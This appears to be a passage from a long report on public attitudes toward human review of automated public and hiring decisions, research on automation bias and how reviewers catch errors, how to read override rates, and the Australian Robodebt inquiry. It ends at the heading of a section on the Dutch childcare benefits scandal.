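In one survey, 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. In each, an AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided. Some systems also offered an explanation, an independent bias audit, a human evaluation from the start, or a human re-review after rejection.

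Among job seekers, human involvement raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.272. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent raised it by 0.285, so human involvement had about the same effect as cutting errors by 19 percentage points. It offset about five points of error in the visa experiment, and an overseer offset about ten in Waldman and Martin's ratings of government decisions. These comparisons are rough because the researchers used different scales and ranges of error. The largest figure comes from the job-seeker experiment, in which the human had the final say and the alternative was an AI deciding alone. The job seekers were also choosing how an employer would judge them, which may matter more to them than a parking permit.

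The re-review after rejection was worth 0.156 on average, and its value barely changed with the error rate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and the result also fell within a stricter limit of 0.03.

This is a problem for the view that appeals matter only for correcting errors. If respondents expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would reduce errors by 5 percentage points in the most accurate system and 15 in the least accurate. Given the weight respondents put on errors, the value of an appeal should then have risen from about 0.07 to 0.21. For the rise to stay below 0.03, they would have to expect appeals to correct only about one wrongful rejection in ten. But an appeal that weak would be worth only about 0.03 on average, so correction would explain roughly a fifth of the value respondents gave it.

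The value of human involvement didn't rise with errors either. It was 0.285 at a 10 percent error rate, 0.289 at 20 percent and 0.239 at 30 percent. Respondents slightly preferred a human who received suggestions on every application to one who saw only those that had passed the AI's screening. That preference stayed the same as errors rose, even though only the first human could accept a good applicant whom the AI would have rejected. Horvath and colleagues had likewise expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of inaccurate systems, but found little evidence that it did.

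This is the best survey evidence that people value procedure for something besides accuracy, but respondents comparing two columns of features may simply count the good ones. A respondent who did this would give an appeal the same credit at every error rate, even if she wanted it only to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues also mention that applicants may doubt that an appeal works when a system makes many errors, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than stated. The appeal was also free and took no time. A further experiment could state how many wrongful rejections the appeal corrects and how many weeks it takes.

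Wang and colleagues also asked respondents directly whether AI hiring was legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that used it. Legitimacy averaged 2.85 out of 5 and willingness to apply 3.24. About 8 percent doubted that it was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job may apply wherever there is one, so a steady flow of applications is not proof that applicants accept an employer's system.

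### Waiting time and wrongful refusals

Claimants who need money for food may care more about speed than job applicants do. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in three studies about the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In the first, a representative sample of 987 Americans considered a benefit application that public servants would take eight weeks to decide. An AI program would decide one to six weeks sooner but make 5 to 30 percent more wrongful refusals. For each of the 36 combinations, respondents moved a slider from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

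On average, respondents accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. In the second study, on Universal Credit, 1,462 people in the UK compared the AI with officials who took four weeks. Those answering for themselves accepted about 5 points more for each week saved, possibly because a week was a larger share of the wait.

The third study suggests that the wording of the question matters too. Its 800 American respondents read that officials took 40 working days and wrongly refused 30 percent of claims, then chose between pairs of AI programs. They accepted a 0.2 percent increase in wrongful refusals for each 1 percent cut in waiting time. To save five working days, they would therefore accept a rise in wrongful refusals from 30 to about 30.75 percent. People may be less willing to trade accuracy for speed when they can see how many claims already go wrong.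 An agency should not use any of these figures to justify wrongly refusing a particular number of people.

The British study also included an AI that was as fast and accurate as the officials. The average answer was 45.4, slightly on the officials' side of the midpoint. Performance cannot explain this preference unless respondents disbelieved the figures, so it supports the idea of a separate goal. But the preference is small, and it concerns officials who decide claims themselves. Respondents did not compare an unreviewed AI decision with one that an official had checked first.

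Dong and colleagues told some of the British respondents that claimants unhappy with the AI's decision could appeal to a public servant. Those respondents believed that they could appeal, but they were not significantly more willing to use the AI. The Max Planck Society's statement about the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes a slight increase in trust, which is more than the paper's figures support.

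This seems to conflict with the hiring and permit experiments, in which appeals mattered a lot. The difference may be because those respondents saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, which made its absence obvious. Each British respondent saw only one arrangement, and those who read nothing about appeals may have assumed that an appeal was available. If so, an agency would gain little by advertising a right that claimants already take for granted, but could lose a lot by removing it. General reassurance may help even less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI had little effect on trust.

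British respondents also said whether their trust in the government would rise or fall if it replaced public servants with each AI program. Answers about trust closely followed answers about the AI, and extra wrongful refusals were more strongly related to lost trust than faster decisions were to gained trust. This links trust to performance, but trust probably also affects how people view the AI. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people in the UK and Japan who already trusted their government were more willing to accept AI in its offices.

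### More trust but less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, separated trust in government from people's sense of control over it. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, each of whom read about a tax office, a welfare office and a court deciding on bail. For each one, the respondent read one of five descriptions. The first described humans doing the work slowly and inconsistently. The second described an AI that worked faster and more consistently. The other three repeated the praise for the AI and added a problem:

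- Dependency: the agency has lost the skills it would need to stop using the AI.
- Contestability: people cannot effectively challenge the AI's decisions.
- Assessability: nobody outside the developer can tell how the AI decides.

Respondents then rated their trust in government and their sense that control was being lost, both from 1 to 7. The averages across the three policy areas were:

| Description | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
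|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the AI as having only benefits raised trust by half a point. This is weaker evidence that trust follows performance than it seems, because one of the two trust questions asked whether the government could be trusted to make "quick and good decisions". People who had just read about faster refunds had an obvious reason to agree.

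The loss of control is harder to explain through performance. Respondents had read only good things about the AI, yet they agreed more strongly that the country was losing control over important decisions and that "anonymous forces" made decisions about their lives. The phrase "anonymous forces" may have made people think of a machine. Even so, an institution can apparently improve its service while making the public feel less in charge of it.

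Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". Early savings encourage a government to use AI more widely. Over time it loses staff who could do the work, and citizens discover that they can't understand or challenge the results. Trust then falls below its starting point. In the experiment, 45.4 percent of people who read about human officials wanted the government to use more AI, compared with 23 percent of those who read only about AI's benefits, perhaps because the government they had read about was already using it. Among those who read about one of the problems, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted less AI.

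The experiment did not track participants over time, so it cannot show that success leads to failure. It shows how people react when somebody points out the problems. A government that kept its experts and a working appeals system might never reach the later stage.

In the contestability descriptions for tax and welfare, an official has to approve every decision, but after staff cuts the officials approve most of them without proper review. The AI also handles the first stage of any appeal. Trust in the tax version was 2.74, compared with 3.72 when the description gave only the AI's benefits and 3.31 for human officials. Learning that the reviewers do very little therefore seems to lower people's trust by more than the AI's efficiency had raised it.

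Besides officials signing off without real review, though, the tax description mentioned uncorrected errors and expensive lawsuits, and called the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". A survey that varied only whether the official reads the file would be more informative. None of the descriptions included reviewers who did their job well, so it is unknown whether effective review would restore the sense of control.

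The welfare results were also weaker than the averages suggest. Trust was 2.97 with human officials and 2.77 with officials who approved AI decisions unread, a difference that was not statistically significant. Respondents may have had little trust to begin with in a welfare office that took four to six weeks and made mistakes. Their sense of lost control still rose by 1.14 points, an effect that a survey measuring only trust would have missed.

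### What opinion polls add

General polls usually find more support for human oversight than these experiments do. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that many Americans want a person to review AI's work in health care, and that 60 percent would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

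The health care poll is closer to human review because it concerns decisions about individual patients. "Human control" in the other poll could mean anything from a doctor checking a scan to preventing a powerful model from escaping its developers. Respondents to that poll were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want human control, and some may favor human control partly to keep people employed. Neither poll shows how much delay or error people would accept in return for human review.

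People may also want safeguards that involve no reviewer. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72 percent of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. This fits the argument that an agency needs public authority for its system as well as someone to check the output.

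### Claimants and everybody else

A national average mostly reflects the majority's views, so it is a poor guide to a minority that feels differently. In the representative American study by Dong and colleagues, welfare recipients were less willing than other respondents to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. They made up only 21 percent of those who answered for themselves, so they lowered the overall average by about 1.2 points. An agency that designed its system around that average would mainly be following the views of people who do not receive benefits.

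In the British study, the average gap between Universal Credit claimants and other people was 5.7 points, and claimants made up 47 percent of those who answered for themselves. If the same gap applied to the AI that was as fast and accurate as officials, claimants scored about 42 and other people about 48. Most of the small preference for officials would then come from claimants, whose income depends on the decision. With the usual share of claimants in the sample, the public would have looked nearly indifferent.

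Asking other people to imagine themselves as claimants did not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues asked some respondents to predict the other group's answers, and in the British study paid them a small bonus for each accurate prediction. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, not a statistically significant error. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not noticeably improve non-claimants' predictions.

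Averages hide other differences too. In the visa experiment, people who preferred to deal with officials in person or by phone chose systems with no human involvement 47 percent of the time and systems with 75 percent human involvement 54 percent of the time. The amount of human involvement had little influence on people who preferred apps. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) points out that surveys underrepresent people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people. Most of these researchers used online panels, which probably include few people who struggle with online benefit forms and may therefore understate how many people want a human to be available.

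Claimants in the third study by Dong and colleagues gave about half as much weight to faster decisions as non-claimants did, but only about 9 percent less weight to wrongful refusals. The study does not show why. Claimants may have learned to plan around a long wait, whereas a wrongful refusal can leave them with no payment at all. An agency that replaces officials with software and promises faster payments is offering claimants a benefit they value less than other people do.

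## Studies of whether reviewers catch errors

In the surveys, people gave agencies credit for having reviewers, though they could not see the reviewers' work. An agency deserves that credit only if its reviewers correct wrong decisions. Experiments and records from working systems show that reviewers catch some errors and miss many others. They seem to do best when they have information about a case that the software lacks.

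### Automation bias and selective adherence

Reviewers can trust software too much. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes automation bias as undue deference to an automated system, in which people disregard contrary information or don't look for it properly. Earlier research links this to a belief that machines are superior and a reluctance to do demanding mental work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act mentions the problem by name.

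Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which she acts on a wrong recommendation (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). The officials who check flagged requests for Universal Credit advances cannot correct errors of omission, because the model does not send them low-scoring requests.

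Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. For example, an official might accept a high fraud score for a claimant with a foreign name but look for an innocent explanation when a claimant with a local name gets the same score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky courts by Stevenson, who found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. Reviewers who do this are exercising judgement, so a manager who worries only about rubber-stamping might not see a problem.

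Reviewers can also ignore good advice, often after seeing the software make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

### Dutch citizens and civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both biases in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

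The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a typical Dutch one for others. The table shows how many participants followed the score and let that teacher go.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
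|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The experiments found no automation bias. Citizens were about as likely to follow an algorithm's score as a consultant's, and civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's. In every group, a large majority rejected the score.

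However, this was a fairly easy test, because the evidence against the score was in the same table and participants had only one decision to make. A reviewer with a queue of files has to find such evidence, and may have seen the software get the previous 200 cases right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

The evidence for selective adherence is weak. Citizens were more likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan surname, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, 6.2 percent followed the score for a teacher with a Dutch surname and 12.9 percent for one with a Moroccan surname. Among participants who thought an algorithm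 had produced it, the shares were 10.6 and 11.6 percent. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, but these figures are not evidence that software makes prejudice worse.

Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go. They took part in February 2021, just after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which tax officials used a discriminatory algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that members of a government-linked panel may also have wanted to look unprejudiced. Nobody knows how long any such effect of the scandal lasted.

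### Professionals choosing whom to hire or lend to

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals a task closer to their own work. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Germany and Italy. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well or repaid a lot.

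About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, despite the warning.

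Yet they hardly deferred to either. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

Reviewers can disagree with software often and still pass on its bias. The generic system pushed every decision in the same direction, whereas the professionals' own preferences partly cancelled out because about half of them had said they preferred male applicants. Over thousands of decisions, a small push in one direction can add up to a large effect.

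The payment scheme may also have mattered. The professionals earned money for choosing applicants who performed well but nothing for treating applicants equally, and the generic system was more accurate than the fair one (about 91 percent versus 85 percent). Many real jobs have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

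This is a problem for the claim that human review protects an organisation's values. A bank may say that it treats men and women equally, but a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayments has a reason to follow a biased model if it predicts repayments well. The Joint Research Centre's longer account of the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving reviewers guidelines on when to override the AI, a way to give their reasons, and data on their own performance and biases.

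### Doctors and a failing system

A reviewer may also have to notice that a system she has learned to trust has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. With the help of an AI, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told in the instructions that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

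In fact, the researchers controlled its recommendations, which were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The recordings had not become harder. Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed some.

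In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and the participants overrode 58 percent of them. A hospital manager who saw that figure might think the doctors were being very careful, but they would have made more correct diagnoses without the AI.

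Contrary to what Schlicker and colleagues expected, making participants commit to an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation did not protect them. In the last block, these participants were right 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The participants who answered first had also become less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

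When real systems fail, they usually don't get everything wrong, and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine. But participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, which many doctors don't have time to do.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

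*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described over-reliance on AI or similar biases, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI at all.

### Child-welfare workers who caught errors

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a technical fault in software used by a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers on the hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the software marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

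The software miscalculated some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where the true figure was higher, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and checked whether the errors had misled the workers.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the call workers investigated almost 60 percent of those where the score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. The investigators who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests the call workers had recognised families who needed help.

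The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those the software had marked by mistake. The 57 percent figure is not quite an error rate, because a family whose score should have been 17 may need a visit as much as one that scores 18.

This kind of fault was also easier to correct because the workers could look up the family's records themselves, which still contained the information that the software had recorded as zero. They would have found it harder to correct a wrong result that the model produced from accurate data.

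The child welfare workers also heard the call. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a social worker considering a report that a couple were using cocaine in a filthy house and had left their one-year-old unsupervised. A colleague who visited had found the house clean and the mother a year sober, but the father said he was using drugs again. A score based on past records could not reflect any of this. GroupLens also credits the workers with reducing racial disparities, the opposite of what selective adherence would predict. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool neither significantly reduced such disparities nor made them worse.

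In Douglas County, Colorado, child-welfare teams paid little attention to a similar score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score, and those teams looked at it only after an initial discussion. A high score changed the decision in two cases.

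The workers accepted the score without question when it matched their own judgment, and usually explained why it must be wrong when it didn't. Some of their explanations were good. They pointed out, for instance, that the tool had no access to the current report and so could not account for a child's recent injury. Others were mistaken, such as the belief that the tool used parents' criminal records. The transcripts show how the teams reasoned, but not whether the children whose cases they closed were safe.

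The Douglas County child-welfare teams and half of the doctors in the heart-sound trial made a decision before seeing the machine's answer. Those doctors often changed their decisions to match it, but the teams almost never did. One likely reason is that the teams had information that the tool lacked, whereas the doctors and the AI were judging the same recording. The teams also decided as a group, and they had learned in training that the score did not require any particular decision.

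### Override rates in working systems

Most agencies do not have a convenient fault that researchers can study. The figure they are most likely to have is the override rate.

Poland's rate was very low. In 2014 the country's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that affected what help they could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how frontline staff profiled every unemployed person through a computer-based interview. According to HIIG, a German institute for internet research, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. The system put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

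In Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, clerks could reject the computer's choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider the decision in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, so they had no formal way to challenge a mistake that the clerk did not correct.

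The evidence from Catalonia is less precise. Prisons there use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that staff assessments seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi* likewise says staff mostly seem to accept the result by default.

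Spain also has an older tool, a table of ten risk factors that prison staff use when deciding on temporary release. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 provincial court decisions in 2024 that cited the table as a compelling reason for granting or refusing release. This count shows that the table has influence, but it can't be used as an override rate because it leaves out cases where a court disagreed with the table or ignored it.

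### How to read an override rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and reviewers change five. The override rate is 0.5 percent, and the reviewers caught at most a quarter of the errors. They caught fewer if any of the five recommendations they changed were right.

The first three rows of this table have the same override rate:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Changed by reviewers | Changes that were corrections | Share of errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
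|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 25% | 15 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

In the last row, the reviewers catch every error but also overturn 80 correct decisions, which leaves four times as many wrong decisions as before. Their override rate of 10 percent might still suggest that they are thorough.

A low override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught, because that share cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. In Poland, if 5 percent of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected fewer than a fifth of the wrong ones. They could have caught at least half only if fewer than 2 percent of the profiles were wrong. An error rate that low would be impressive for a questionnaire with fixed answers, though it is hard to say what counts as the wrong profile for an unemployed person.

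RisCanvi is harder to judge, because agreeing with the tool may often be sensible. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza says it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on participants who included professionals familiar with the original, and found that participants made more accurate predictions with its support.

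Even so, similar accuracy alone does not explain near-constant agreement. Suppose an expert and a tool each make a correct yes-or-no prediction for 80 percent of prisoners, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent, so they will agree only 68 percent of the time. If they agree much more often than that, they may be relying on the same evidence and making the same mistakes, or the expert may be following the tool.

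The errors that prison staff should have caught are also difficult to count. Eticas Foundation cites a Catalan study of 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated as high or medium risk, 42.7 percent did not reoffend while on leave. Their ratings were not necessarily wrong, because someone with a high risk of reoffending may still not do so. Nobody can know whether the prisoners whom the authorities kept inside would have reoffended on leave.

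The tool has changed since then, and some of its errors would be hard for an individual reviewer to notice. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit firm Dribia examined Catalan data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality. But Dribia also found that the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A prison psychologist who reads one file at a time probably can't see a pattern like this, which an auditor can find in five years of records.

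An agency could test whether its reviewers catch errors by having a second team decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample would have to be large. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, 1,000 cases will contain only about 20 errors. If the reviewers caught five of those, their true success rate could plausibly be from 11 to 47 percent. A cheaper method is to mix invented files with known errors into the reviewers' queue. No real claimant would be affected by the reviewers' decisions on those files.

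The agency should also compare override rates for different groups. If reviewers change 15 percent of high fraud scores for one group and 5 percent for another group of the same size, the agency cannot detect selective adherence from the overall rate of 10 percent. The gap would not prove prejudice, since the software might make more mistakes about the first group, but the agency would know where to look.

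### What reviewers need

Independent information may be the most important condition. Allegheny's call workers could check the original records and had details from the call, and the Dutch participants had a written evaluation to set against the score. In the heart-sound and mammogram experiments, the doctors had much the same evidence as the supposed AI. The Joint Research Centre also deliberately gave its professionals the same facts about applicants that the AI used, so they had little basis for spotting its mistakes. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not proof, but it suggests that an agency should give reviewers the claimant's documents and a way to contact her, as well as the score.

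Reviewers also need time to use the information. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and sometimes as long as 40, while many Polish clerks had no time to consider a profile properly. The doctors, who had unlimited replays, showed that time alone is not enough.

Competence means being able to do the job without the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably mattered that Allegheny's workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether workers who start later will be as good at spotting its mistakes. An agency could have new staff decide some cases without a score, which would also show whether their skills were holding up. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without it, even experienced reviewers have trouble learning when to trust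 the software.

Reviewers need real authority to refuse a recommendation. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close cases marked as mandatory, but they still closed about a third of them. Polish clerks had the formal power to disagree but almost never used it, partly because they feared the consequences. Nevada's plan would create a less obvious penalty than a reprimand by giving extra work to referees who disagreed. An agency can ask for reasons for disagreement without creating this penalty if it also asks for reasons in a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed.

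Even in good working conditions, reviewers will miss some kinds of fault. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect when a system is deteriorating, because they can monitor its results across many patients. A benefits agency could do the same by tracking how often the software refuses people from different groups and how often appeals succeed.

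Providing these conditions for every decision takes a lot of staff time. At 12 minutes a file, one person would need about 2,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to review all 10,000 decisions in the earlier benefits example. Reviewing only the 400 appeals would take about 80 hours. Appeals also help provide independent information, because a claimant who challenges a refusal can tell the reviewer what the software left out.

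## Public inquiries into failed automated decisions

Careful reviewers can correct mistakes in individual files, but sometimes the rule applied to every file is wrong. Automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and England each led to a national scandal, and Amsterdam abandoned another system before it could cause one. People already had some part in all four systems, and adding reviewers would have fixed the main problem in at most one of them.

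### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge Beach (2026) describes how software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person did not explain the discrepancy, the government decided that they owed a debt.

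Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, which makes it look as if she hid A$500 each time she reported. But the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so she owed nothing.

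Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before this, but treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. An overview from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, describes the older process and is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, selecting those with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the person concerned and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to provide payment details.

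Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken staff more than 40 years at the old rate. The expected savings therefore depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some had to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

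According to Beach, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The number who paid is weak evidence of whether they accepted the debts, because the government could take money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

In 2015, before Robodebt's online system started, staff ran a manual version of the scheme. Like the online system, it used tax data to raise a debt when somebody did not reply, so the method was just as flawed with a person involved. The older reviews had protected people because staff had to get better evidence before claiming money back. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the technology lawyer Raymond Sun's summary of the Commission's message, "There should have been a human in the loop", which is therefore only partly right.

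A reviewer also could not have made the scheme lawful. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A paper that went to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new law was necessary and falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who heard appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it. Human review could thus help the people who appealed without changing the policy for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of senior staff.

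The Robodebt Royal Commission's main recommendations on automation were a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, publication of rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to audit automated decisions. It also wanted more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. It did not recommend that a person approve every automated decision, although iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes it as wanting systems designed "with human agency at [their] centre".

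An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains that the government has still not created the legal framework or the auditor. It also describes newer programs in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is accurate, people have a right of appeal but can do very little to contest the decision. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures.

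Financial redress has taken years. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that in 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. A court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that supported the more serious claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

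Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people will share the robodebt compensation, an average of A$3,800 each before deductions. Those who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence, or ask for an individual assessment that may pay much more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* in October 2026, the fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, while individual payments would begin in mid-2028. Victims of the automated scheme must therefore choose between a quick standard payment and waiting more than a year longer for somebody to consider their case.

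### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

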